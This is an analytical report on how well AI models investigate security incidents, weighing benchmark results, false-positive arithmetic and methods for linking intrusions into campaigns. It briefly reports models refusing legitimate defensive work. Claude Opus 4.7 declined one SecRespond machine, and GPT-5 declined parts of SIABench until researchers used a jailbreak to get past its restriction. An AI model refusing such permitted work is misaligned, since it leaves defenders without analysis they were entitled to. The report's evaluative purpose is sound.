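The reported figures are less than $0.10 and under four minutes per investigation. The most accurate version cost about $0.10 and took 185 seconds. A version with Kimi-K2.5 cost $0.09 and took 109 seconds, but its success rate was only 85.1%, and one with DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.13 and took nearly six minutes. These costs cover only model use, not log storage or the analysts who check the results. They are still very low, given that a person at the same SOC needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert.

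### The entry point and the rest of the attack

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI on reconstructing everything an attacker did, which is a broader task than finding the entry point. They rebuilt 56 attacks from published threat reports, hid them among normal activity, and varied which logs the AI could see. The main comparison covered eleven models and ten of the attacks. Each investigation began with three leads, two of which were harmless.

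The score depends on whether the model has enough evidence for each of the attacker's actions. Establishing an action often takes more than one record. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, while another shows which program process 4312 was. With all the logs available, 70.1% of the actions that the evidence could establish needed at least two records.

On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions they could have established, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. The second figure may understate what they understood, because an action doesn't count if the report omits any necessary record. It is still more useful to an analyst who wants to check the report without repeating the investigation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, makes the related point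 that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully.

The results were also less stable than the averages suggest. When the models lost the network logs and had to rely on records from individual machines, 35.5% of the actions they had previously documented no longer had adequate citations, even though the remaining logs still contained the evidence. The overall share of actions with adequate citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points because newly documented actions offset most of the loss. A SOC can't assume that an AI analyst will find the same parts of an attack when the available logs change.

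These results don't contradict SherAgent's 92.2%. Most of the attack chains Li and colleagues examined had three to ten steps, and their system only had to find where the chain began.

### A correct timeline can miss the cause

A timeline gives the order of events, but the SOC also needs a cause it can fix. An AI analyst can get the cause wrong by treating closeness in time as causation. In one of SherAgent's errors, a malicious connection could have come from any of several browser processes, and the logs didn't show which. SherAgent chose the process closest in time to the connection, and this guess looked the same as every other link in its report.

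An AI analyst can get every link right and still miss the weakness that let the attack succeed. In Tom's case, it could reproduce all eight rows of the table without mentioning that the firm's computers allow macros in documents from strangers. That setting may have been in place for years, and it doesn't appear in the graph because nothing happened to it that morning. If the SOC only deletes quote.docm and blocks the sender and the upload address, the same trick will work next week from a different address. Backward search finds the first action, but to find the weakness, somebody has to ask what change would have stopped the attack, and then look at settings, software versions and permissions.

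Several answers may be good, because the firm could block macros, filter such attachments, or stop Word from starting PowerShell. A test that accepts only one root cause could mark a useful answer wrong.

SherAgent's success rate doesn't measure whether it finds the weakness. For a downloaded file, the investigation can end once the system finds that a browser created the file and identifies the matching web address. The SOC can then block the address and look for other people who downloaded the file, but these findings don't explain why the file could run.

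Li and colleagues have data that could test whether SherAgent leads people to the right fix. About 40% of the alerts they studied recurred frequently, some for more than a week, which they take as a strong sign that earlier investigations had missed how the attacker got in. If SherAgent works, such alerts should become rarer, but they don't report whether this happened.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* has a similar limitation. Its 7,542 questions are generated from investigation graphs, so they mostly test whether a model can recover what is in the graph. APTInvestBench's scoring also counts the attacker's actions, so a report could get full marks without saying what to repair.

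### Tests that ask for the weakness

In *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether AI can find the cause. They attacked 13 kinds of online service in a laboratory and recorded the network traffic of 20 incidents. For each incident, they asked AI agents whether the attack succeeded, which service was the target, whether that service was vulnerable, and which flaw the attacker used. The agents had to identify the flaw by its exact number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

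For four of the services, the test includes the same attack on a version with a security flaw and on a version without it. An agent that only recognises the attack will get one of each pair wrong. To get both right, it has to work out whether the flaw was there, so the pairs test whether the agent can explain an attack's success as well as describe the attack.

The agents, which all used the 2024 model GPT-4o, did badly. The best one identified the service in 42.3% of cases and the flaw in 14.3%. No agent correctly judged whether the attack had succeeded in more than 23.5% of cases, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. De Santis and colleagues counted aborted investigations as wrong and checked answers by matching text, so the low scores may partly reflect missing or badly phrased answers.

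Some of the same researchers soon raised the success rate in identifying the flaw from 14% to 68% with *CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also reached 80% on ten further incidents involving flaws from 2025. The system divides the work among specialised agents and stores findings outside the model's limited working memory. This is rapid progress, but the test data is much cleaner than a SOC's because the traffic is unencrypted and someone has already removed everything unrelated to the attack.

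CVE numbers also cover only some of the causes of intrusions. A well-known flaw often has a recognisable attack pattern and a page on the web, so an agent can sometimes name it without reconstructing much of the intrusion. Tom's macro setting and the remote-access service that let Dana's intruder in with only a password have no CVE numbers, so an agent could do very well on CFA-Bench and still miss both.

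In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cover weak settings as well as software flaws. They attacked ten cloud machines and gave 23 models a copy of each machine's disk, the alerts and the results of security scans. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered an alert. Each model had to investigate, then propose how to repair the damage and close the weaknesses.

The investigation and the repair plan are scored separately. The investigation score combines whether the model found each problem on the machine, gave enough evidence for it and attributed it to the right root cause. If these three parts count equally, a model that never identified a root cause could still get 67%, so GPT-5.5's score of 70.7% is hard to interpret. Its repair plan score of 36.0% is more revealing.

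Every model did worse on the repair plan than on the investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results, with 79.0% on the investigation and 65.7% on the repair plan, but these cover only nine of the ten machines because it refused on safety grounds to investigate the last one. The models usually proposed a correct first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out the rest, such as replacing stolen passwords. Some of the missing steps were for cleaning up after the attack, so a low repair score doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the cause. But a SOC that followed such a plan could easily leave the attacker a way back in.

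SecRespond used three language models as graders, and all three were also among the models it tested. A more direct check, which none of these tests includes, would be to apply the proposed repair to a copy of the machine and repeat the attack. If the attack still worked, the model would have missed something important, however complete its timeline was.

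## How often AI analysts are wrong, and what that means at real alert volumes

False alarms already make security teams respond slowly and miss attacks, according to Anand and colleagues. An AI analyst that reconstructs intrusions well could make this worse if it also finds intrusions in harmless activity. To judge whether the AI helps, a security team needs to know how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses attacks, and how rare attacks are.

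### Triage in AuditBench

AuditBench, which Anand and colleagues published in June 2026, measures both kinds of error. They recorded 25 of its 51 scenarios in their own lab and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of system logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. For triage, the OpTC part has five attacks and ten stretches of harmless activity, each lasting two minutes or less. Five of the harmless stretches are false alarms from Velox, a recent anomaly detector that the team ran on logs from before the attacks began. A SOC would want an AI analyst to dismiss alerts like these.

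The logs were too long for some models to read at once, so software cut them into chunks of up to 400 lines and the models judged each chunk separately.

| Model | OpTC attacks caught | Harmless OpTC chunks flagged | Lab attacks caught | Harmless lab chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8.3%) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8.3%) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
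| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (16.6%) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79.3%) | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80.0%) | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |

The perfect scores on OpTC attacks are less impressive than they look, because a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any of the scenario's three to seven chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is almost no evidence that it can recognise an attack. GPT-5's result is stronger evidence, because a program that flagged 8.3% of chunks at random would catch all five only about once in 200 tries.

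Five attacks are also too few to establish a true positive rate. A model that catches 55% of attacks would still catch all five about once in 20 tries. Llama 4 Maverick's lab results show how misleading a small sample can be. It flagged none of the 21 harmless lab chunks but one in six of the harmless OpTC chunks.

Anand and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by rewriting the models' instructions. They studied the models' mistakes on some of the lab scenarios, added more precise descriptions of what attackers do, and told the models to deliberate before giving a verdict. The table shows the results with the revised instructions, which made Llama 4 Maverick considerably better at triage but Gemini 2.5 Flash worse. The models rated their suspicion as low, medium or high, and only "high" counted as a flag. Counting "medium" as well mostly added false alarms without catching more attacks.

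All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the table still helps work out how good a model would have to be.

### From an error rate to a workload

Suppose a SOC examines N items, and a share p of them are real attacks. There are then pN attacks and (1 − p)N harmless items. If the AI analyst has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, it flags pTN attacks and (1 − p)FN harmless items. Dividing the flagged attacks by everything flagged gives the precision, and N cancels out:

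precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If 10 of 10,000 items are real attacks, p is 0.1%. An AI analyst that catches all ten and has GPT-5's false positive rate of 8.28% would also flag about 827 of the 9,990 harmless items. Its precision would be 10 out of 837, or 1.2%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,992 | 0.1% |
| 8.28% | 827 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
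| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

Even if a newer model had a tenth of GPT-5's false positive rate, nine out of ten of its flags would still be false. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about as low as the share of alerts that are real attacks.

AuditBench's 145 harmless chunks are too few to show whether a model is that good. A model with a false positive rate of 0.1% would probably raise no false alarms on them, but a model with a rate of 1% would also have a fair chance of raising none. To be reasonably confident that a model's rate is below 0.1%, you'd need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 harmless items.

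The example is an illustration, because 8.28% is a rate per chunk of log and a SOC deals with whole alerts. AuditBench's ten harmless OpTC scenarios average 14.5 chunks each, so a model has many chances to wrongly flag something in each scenario. GPT-5's 12 wrong flags could all have come from one scenario, or they could have touched all ten, which would make its false positive rate per scenario 100%. But an AI analyst that looked at all the chunks together, or could query other records, might dismiss some of those flags before reporting anything.

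N-able's SOC processed about 2,490 alerts a day in 2025. If nearly all of them were harmless, a false positive rate of 8.28% would produce about 206 false alarms a day. At the SOC that uses SherAgent, a person takes 10 to 20 minutes to check a serious alert. At that pace, checking the false alarms would take 34 to 69 hours of work every day.

The same formula shows why vendors' claims of high accuracy are not very informative. Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the example, a program that closed every alert without examining it would be 99.9% accurate and miss all ten attacks. So readers can't judge Prophet Security's claim of accuracy above 98% without knowing how many of the alerts were real attacks and how many of those the product caught.

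Precision also depends heavily on how many of the alerts reaching the AI analyst are real attacks. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is an attack by T/F, which is about 12 with the GPT-5 figures and 1.25 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If one in ten of the alerts from a SOC's detectors were real, the GPT-5 figures would give a precision of 57%. Two companies with different detectors could therefore buy the same product and reasonably disagree about whether it works.

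*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test that includes 135 alerts for triage, and reports strong results. But 55 of those alerts, or 41%, are real attacks. A model with good precision on that set could have very poor precision in a SOC where one alert in a thousand is real.

### Missed attacks

AuditBench measures how much of an attack the models miss, using tasks on data exfiltration, persistence and lateral movement. The models did best on exfiltration, where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both cases in the OpTC logs without a false alarm, though two cases is a very small sample. On persistence, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four cases but raised 34 false alarms, while GPT-5 found three and raised three false alarms.

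Lateral movement was much harder to detect. The OpTC logs contain 19 instances, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7. It also reported 30 false ones, so about four out of five of its reports were wrong. Its official false positive rate on this task is only 0.05%, because Anand and colleagues divide the false reports by all 61,121 log lines. A buyer who saw only that percentage would not know that most of the model's reports were wrong.

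The models had advantages that an AI analyst in a SOC wouldn't have. Each lateral movement scenario covers 20 seconds around a known attack and has at most 2,041 lines. None of the attackers tried to deceive a language model, and the triage task leaves out attacks whose traces are spread over long periods.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests models on threat hunting, which means looking for attackers without an alert to start from. It uses recordings of 106 attack procedures on Windows machines. For each hunt, software combines some of these recordings into a simulated campaign, shifts the times, disguises the names, and produces a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The model queries the database and has to submit the exact time of every malicious event it finds.

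The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found all of them in any run. Chona and colleagues set a pass mark of flagging at least half the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic, which they consider the minimum for running a SOC without supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

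These results are bad, but the 3.8% is a share of malicious records, not of attacks. One attack can leave many malicious records, and finding a few of them could be enough for a SOC to start an investigation. A human analyst who had found the intruder's account would probably not list the exact time of everything the account did.

The answer key also favours conventional detectors. Chona and colleagues derived it from rules written in Sigma, which *The Exclusion Ratchet (2026)* describes as a common format for detection rules that works with many SIEM systems. A detector running the same rules would find nearly every event in the answer key. A model that flagged something malicious that no rule covered would presumably get no credit.

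Press coverage gives a much higher figure. *MSSP Alert's New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46%, just short of the 50% needed to pass. The two figures probably measure different things. If a few tactics account for most of the malicious events, a model that does badly on those will find a tiny share of all events but can still have a respectable average across tactics. *Black Hat MEA's Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a round of more than 880 runs, with up to 50 queries allowed per hunt, in which none of the 11 models passed.

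Kumar is also the chief executive of Simbian, which sells an AI analyst and so benefits if models look weak on their own but strong inside its product. In a press release on Business Wire, Simbian claims 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but this figure has the same problem as Prophet's. The low scores are more credible, because the task is demanding and other tests also find that models struggle when they aren't told where to look. In SecRespond, the test of compromised cloud machines, Wang and colleagues found that models could deal with problems that had triggered alerts but often missed traces that hadn't. The models' average detection score for persistence was 58.8%, and none of them found and repaired everything on any of the ten machines.

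### Why other tests give much higher scores

The main part of SIABench has 25 incidents and 229 questions about them, which Jajodia and colleagues took mostly from platforms that train junior analysts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of 11 models, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident. That is much higher than 3.8%, although both results come from recent models that could run their own searches.

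A large part of the difference is that the questions reveal what to look for. One of the original questions was which address was responsible for the port scan (a check of a machine for ways in). That wording reveals that there was a scan and that it came from a single address. Jajodia and colleagues changed the question to whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, where it came from. This is fairer, but it still directs the model to check for scanning, whereas deciding what to check is much of the work in a real investigation.

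A model can also answer most questions correctly but get few whole incidents right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in 5, with an average of 80.7%. An incident has about nine questions, so a model that is right four times out of five will usually get at least one wrong. Some errors also cause others. If a model fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic, for example, it can't answer anything about what the document did. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, such dependencies were the most common reason for failure.

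*ExCyTIn-Bench* also uses guided questions, but the model has to search through 57 tables of Microsoft logs. For each question, the model gets an alert and some related details, such as an account or an address, and has to find something further along the attack. The test set has 589 questions. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer that contains the last step before the solution earns 0.4. The best average was 0.606, for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.293 for GPT-4o. Because the average includes partial credit, at most 60.6% of the answers were fully correct, and the true share is probably somewhat lower.

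These scores roughly follow how much help the models get and how much data they have to search, but the tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor matters. Other work supports the idea that guidance helps. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting (2025)* found that models did better with a standard sequence of steps than when they reasoned freely. In an earlier Simbian test, described in *SecurityInfoWatch's Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, every model completed 61% to 67% of the tasks in an alert investigation when Simbian's software had divided it into clearly defined steps. SherAgent's advantage over the workflow it replaced is another example.

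The newest models score higher still. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. Its 31 scored questions cover a website defacement and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

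But Splunk released this data in 2017, and the answers have been online for years. Kassianik and colleagues therefore also asked the questions without giving the models any logs or tools:

| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
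| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about half the points without seeing any evidence, probably because the answers were in their training data. Claude Fable 5's score is more informative because it had few of the answers beforehand and must have found most of them in the logs. But the test was heavily guided. For 23 of the 31 questions, the models received the answers to earlier questions, and after each wrong answer they got a hint in exchange for some points.

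Jajodia and colleagues checked for memorised answers by testing some models on cases that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions on such cases correctly, close to its overall average. This suggests memorisation doesn't explain its SIABench score, though 20 questions is a small sample.

Spending more money doesn't necessarily help. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the budget for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,938 with the larger budget. Weak models kept searching after they had already missed the important record. Results can also change between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% when Kassianik and colleagues ran it again after OpenAI had verified their account, and they can't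 tell whether the verification contributed to the drop.

Some models also refuse to do security work. GPT-5 at first declined parts of SIABench on policy grounds, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A company could hardly rely on jailbreaks to run its SOC, and an AI analyst's refusal to examine malware has the same practical effect as missing it.

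### What the errors look like

False alarms would matter less if an analyst could spot them from the explanation. Anand and colleagues found that when models correctly flagged an attack, their explanations of it were mostly accurate. On a scale of 1 to 5, the explanations averaged 3.79 for triage and between 4.23 and 4.64 for the other tasks. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the tested models, but its scores were usually within a point of human ratings on a sample of 30 explanations.

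This doesn't help much with false alarms, whose explanations can be just as specific. In one harmless scenario, the computer ran a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Gemini 2.5 Pro called this the "most damning evidence" of an attack, and GPT-5 pointed out that the name of the file it ran implied the deletion of security logs. Both models described something that was really in the records. But while an intruder might well create such a task to hide their tracks, an administrator might create one with the same name to free up disk space.

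In 18 of the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared, the models relied heavily on names like this. Four of the 19 would be hard for anyone to judge without knowing the organisation. They included changes to Outlook's spam settings and an outgoing connection from PowerShell. DARPA labels this activity harmless, but a cautious SOC might want to be alerted to it.

Each false alarm usually came from only one or two models. Anand and colleagues suggest that a SOC could run several models and report only what they agree on. This would probably remove many false alarms, but it would also discard attacks that most models miss. The five models found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of the 19 lateral movements in the OpTC logs. If three models had to agree on each one, the group could have found at most five.

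As models improve, a larger share of their failures also seem to be wrong answers, which are harder for an analyst to notice than questions the model gave up on. In SIABench, GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on only 1.6% and answered 11.5% wrongly. Wrong answers made up 63% of Claude's failures, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's.

### Compared with what SOCs do now

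To be worth using, an AI analyst only has to be better than what the SOC already does. AuditBench doesn't show whether it is, because Anand and colleagues didn't have human analysts judge the same scenarios. They took five false alarms from Velox, but that doesn't show how often Velox is wrong. SIABench aims to measure models against the work of a junior analyst, but a score on training exercises doesn't show how often junior analysts make mistakes on the job.

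The comparison could still favour an AI analyst with poor precision. If a team had time to investigate only 500 of the 10,000 alerts, ten of which are real attacks, and picked them at random, it would find on average one attack in every two such batches. If an AI analyst with the GPT-5 figures first reduced the alerts to 837, the same 500 investigations would find about six of the ten attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's false positive rate, about 8,000 alerts would remain, and the team would be hardly any better off.

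Real teams use severity ratings and experience to pick alerts, rather than picking at random, so the true gain would be smaller. It might be very small for a SOC whose ratings are already good. A SOC would have to measure its own detectors and analysts to find out.

A low number of false alarms doesn't prove that the current system is accurate, either. SOCs often reduce false alarms by adding exclusions to their detection rules, for example to ignore a particular backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist. A Sigma rule checks each record in isolation, so an exclusion for the backup program also stops the rule from firing when an intruder uses that program. If an AI analyst could triage the extra alerts cheaply, a SOC might be able to remove some exclusions and detect more attacks, even though its false positive rate would rise.

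Missed attacks are much harder to count than false alarms. Suppose the AI analyst catches nine of the ten attacks but closes the alert for the tenth, leaving it among about 9,160 closed alerts. If people rechecked a random 100 of those, they would have roughly a 1% chance of finding it, so the system would almost certainly appear to have missed nothing. A SOC would learn more by staging attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the AI analyst closes.

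## Can AI tell that separate incidents belong to one campaign?

Analysts may still discover a missed attack if somebody connects it to an intrusion elsewhere. If another engineering firm had found the fake login page that fooled Dana and shared its address, Dana's SOC could have searched its records for visits to that page. Some security companies have used software for years to suggest such connections to analysts, who might have missed them. There is much less evidence that software can confirm a connection without a person.

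AI can wrongly group intrusions by different attackers into one campaign (a false merge) or leave one campaign's intrusions in separate groups (a false split).

### Linking alerts inside one organisation

Many products that promise to correlate attacks only group alerts within a single organisation, which is easier. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), this grouping can turn hundreds of related alerts into one incident. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system that does this in Microsoft Defender. It links two alerts if they share one of 17 kinds of trace within a set time. Alerts from the same cloud session can be up to 48 hours apart, but alerts that share only an IP address can be at most 8 hours apart, presumably because unrelated users often share addresses.

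Freitas and Gharib report 99% accuracy for GraphWeaver, based on customer feedback and expert investigations. If that means 1% of links are false, large incidents could still be unreliable. GraphWeaver keeps only the links needed to connect an incident's alerts, so an incident of 101 alerts has 100 links. If errors were independent, about 63% of incidents that size would contain at least one false link. Most incidents have only a few alerts and would rarely contain one. In the worst case, which Freitas and Gharib call a "black hole", all of a company's alerts start linking to one another.

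An AI analyst may inherit these mistakes. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that starts from an incident that other software has already assembled, then searches for further evidence. If that incident mixes two intrusions, the agent starts by wrongly treating them as one.

Microsoft also offers a search for similar past incidents at the same organisation, described in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024). Security researchers judged one suggested match for each of 1,000 incidents and found 94% relevant and 2% dissimilar. The search helps analysts see how colleagues handled comparable cases. But a match could count as relevant because of a shared attack pattern, and unrelated attackers often use the same patterns, so a relevant match may not belong to the same campaign.

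### How software compares intrusions

Comparing intrusions at different organisations takes six steps:

1. Extract the indicators and TTPs from each intrusion's logs, files and reports.
2. Replace different names for the same thing with one name.
3. Give rare features more weight than common ones.
4. Compute how similar the intrusions are.
5. Put sufficiently similar intrusions into clusters.
6. Check the links that hold each cluster together.

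A program can compare cases only if it can extract the evidence it needs from them. *ADAPT it!* (Saha, Blasco and colleagues, 2024) presents ADAPT, a program that compares malicious files by their text, functions, capabilities and embedded web addresses. It would not help with Dana's case if the intruder used only a stolen password and ordinary tools.

Names cause trouble because one group can have several. About 35% of the files that Saha, Blasco and colleagues collected carried more than one group name or alias. Files from Lazarus, a North Korean group, also appeared under "Bluenoroff", "AppleJeus" and "Hidden Cobra". Cleaning up the labels reduced 172 group tags to 92 groups. Without this step, a program could split one attacker's work into several groups. Joining names too freely is also a risk, because a single mistaken alias can merge two real groups.

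*Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) explains how the security company FireEye weighted features using TF-IDF, a formula that multiplies how often a term appears in one group's records by the logarithm of how rare it is across all groups. Suppose there are 1,000 groups. A tool that two of them use gets a rarity weight of ln(1000/2), or 6.2, while a technique that 900 use gets ln(1000/900), or 0.1. If both appear equally often in a group's records, the tool counts about 60 times as much.

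FireEye computed separate similarity scores for malware, infrastructure and other topics. Its analysts couldn't weight these topics without bias, so the company trained a model to set the weights. Too few real pairs had known answers, so its data scientists made artificial groups by drawing random records from well-known attackers, and counted two groups from the same attacker as a match. This probably made the task too easy, because random samples of one attacker's records cover the same years and tools, whereas a new campaign may use different ones. Berninger says the program helped analysts discover or justify dozens of merges, but doesn't report how many of its suggestions were wrong.

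A common way to form clusters is to start with every item on its own and repeatedly join the two most similar clusters. Somebody has to decide when the program should stop, because stopping early leaves more false splits and stopping late makes more false merges. Checking the links afterwards can correct some of these errors. Unit 42 gives each piece of evidence default scores for its credibility and for the reliability of its source.

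### How each similarity measure fails

The simplest comparison checks whether two incidents share exactly the same file hash, domain name or address. A match is strong evidence if only one attacker uses the matching item. But a hosting company may put thousands of websites on one IP address, and a program that treats the address as belonging to one attacker will produce false merges. Exact matching also produces false splits when an attacker changes a file's hash by altering the file slightly.

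Set overlap compares lists of features. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of features two intrusions share by the number that appear in either. If each has eight features and they share six, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. That is the threshold *Tracking What Works* (2026) uses to group gaming-related infections by infostealers, malware that steals passwords and other data. Plain Jaccard similarity counts a common administration tool as much as a custom one, so it can group unrelated intrusions that use the same common tools. It can also separate related intrusions when the records are uneven. If one company recorded twenty features and another recorded only five, all among those twenty, the score would be 0.25.

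A text embedding turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing these numbers can connect two descriptions of the same attack that share few words, but it can also connect unrelated attacks whose reports reuse the same background paragraph about a malware family. ADAPT also applies embeddings to web addresses, and in one example it treats three addresses on the same domain as similar because they differ only in a number. If that domain belonged to a hosting company that gave each customer a numbered address, the similarity would show only that the attackers used the same host.

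Graphs of shared infrastructure link intrusions through the servers, domains and certificates they have in common. They can reveal that two intrusions with no shared traces are both connected to a third, but false links can join unrelated intrusions in the same way. Even a small error rate per pair can therefore ruin the result. If a program compares 1,000 unrelated intrusions and wrongly links 0.2% of the 499,500 pairs, it creates about 1,000 false links. If those links fell at random, they would join roughly 800 of the intrusions into one cluster. Real errors tend to gather around things like popular hosting companies, so the clusters would look different in practice.

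*TIBlender* (2026) uses a language model to deal with this problem. The system groups social media posts about attacks by shared indicators and similar text. The model then splits clusters that seem to mix campaigns, based on the target organisation, how the attackers got in and the type of threat. Its designers would rather split too often than leave campaigns mixed. This is sensible, since an analyst can join two clusters later, while a mixed cluster makes every later comparison with it less reliable. But splitting by target could separate the victims of one campaign, and Dana's firm would need to see that those victims are connected.

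### What a shared feature is worth

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much a shared feature should count. Let S mean that a new intrusion belongs with group A, a set of earlier intrusions, and let D mean that it doesn't. Let F be a feature of the new intrusion. By Bayes' rule:

P(S given F) = P(F given S) × P(S) / P(F)

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F):

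P(S given F) / P(D given F) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(F given S) / P(F given D)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the feature appears in A's intrusions divided by how often it appears in others. It multiplies the odds that the new intrusion belongs with A.

Suppose a custom tool appears in 30% of A's intrusions and 0.1% of others. The likelihood ratio is 30/0.1, or 300. If the analyst gave the connection a 10% chance before finding the tool, the odds were 1 to 9. Finding the tool raises them to 300 to 9, or a probability of about 97%.

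| Finding | Rate in A's intrusions | Rate in others | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom tool present | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 97% |
| Common technique present | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Custom tool absent | 70% | 99.9% | 0.7 | 7% |

The common technique provides little evidence of a connection, even though most of A's intrusions use it. The tool's absence isn't strong evidence against a connection, because A usually works without it.

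The 97% depends heavily on the starting probability. If a program compared the new intrusion with many groups and there was no particular reason to suspect A, the starting probability might be 0.1%, and finding the tool would raise it to only 23%.

It also depends on the 0.1%, which is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing about thousands of other intrusions. If A's developer had quietly sold the tool and it actually appeared in 1% of other intrusions, the ratio would drop to 30 and the probability from 97% to 77%. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) warn in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* that a behaviour that seems unique to one group may turn up in another as more reports appear.

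### When features come together

It is tempting to multiply the likelihood ratios of all the shared features. That is correct only if the features are independent, both within A's intrusions and within the others. In general, a second feature G contributes:

P(G given F and S) / P(G given F and D)

Suppose the custom tool always creates a temporary file with an odd name, and nothing else does. Anyone who runs the tool leaves the file, whether they belong to A or not. So once the analyst knows about the tool, both probabilities in the formula for the file are 1, and the chance stays at 97%. The file name by itself also has a ratio of 300, so an analyst who counted it as separate evidence would multiply the two ratios to get 90,000 and wrongly raise the chance from 10% to 99.99%.

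Weaker connections between features are easier to overlook. Techniques are often used together, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent can overstate the evidence. Ten common techniques with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to 6.2 and raise a 10% chance to 41%. ATT&CK has separate entries for the malicious attachment in Tom's case, his opening it and the use of PowerShell, so one trick can look like three independent matches. Threat reports have the same problem. If three companies repeat a finding from a fourth, an AI analyst that reads all four reports still has only one piece of evidence.

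### How distinctive attackers are

Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero used ATT&CK and Malpedia, an open library of malware families and attackers, to measure how many groups have a feature that no other group shares. Only 34% of the 152 groups in their version of ATT&CK had a unique technique, while 72 groups used malicious email attachments and 69 used PowerShell.

Software looked more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73% of groups used a program that no other group did. In Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, only 24% did, partly because little-known groups have few reports. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero combined both sources and added exploited flaws and techniques from more reports, but 64% of groups still had nothing unique.

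It is still possible to recognise those groups, because a combination of features can be distinctive even when each one is fairly common. If two tools each appear in 1% of other intrusions and are independent, only one in 10,000 of those intrusions will have both.

Lists of techniques alone seem too vague to show that incidents belong to one campaign. In *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025) tried to sort ATT&CK's campaigns into clusters by their techniques. The best clusterings scored between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that clusters overlap. The sequences of techniques that campaigns shared were about as long as in randomised campaigns, so much of the similarity is explained by certain techniques being popular. Even campaigns by the same group often had quite different sequences. But ATT&CK lists only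 what investigators reported, and it leaves out the order of events, which Ferraz and colleagues had to approximate. The exact commands and settings, which Unit 42 also compares, could still link these campaigns.

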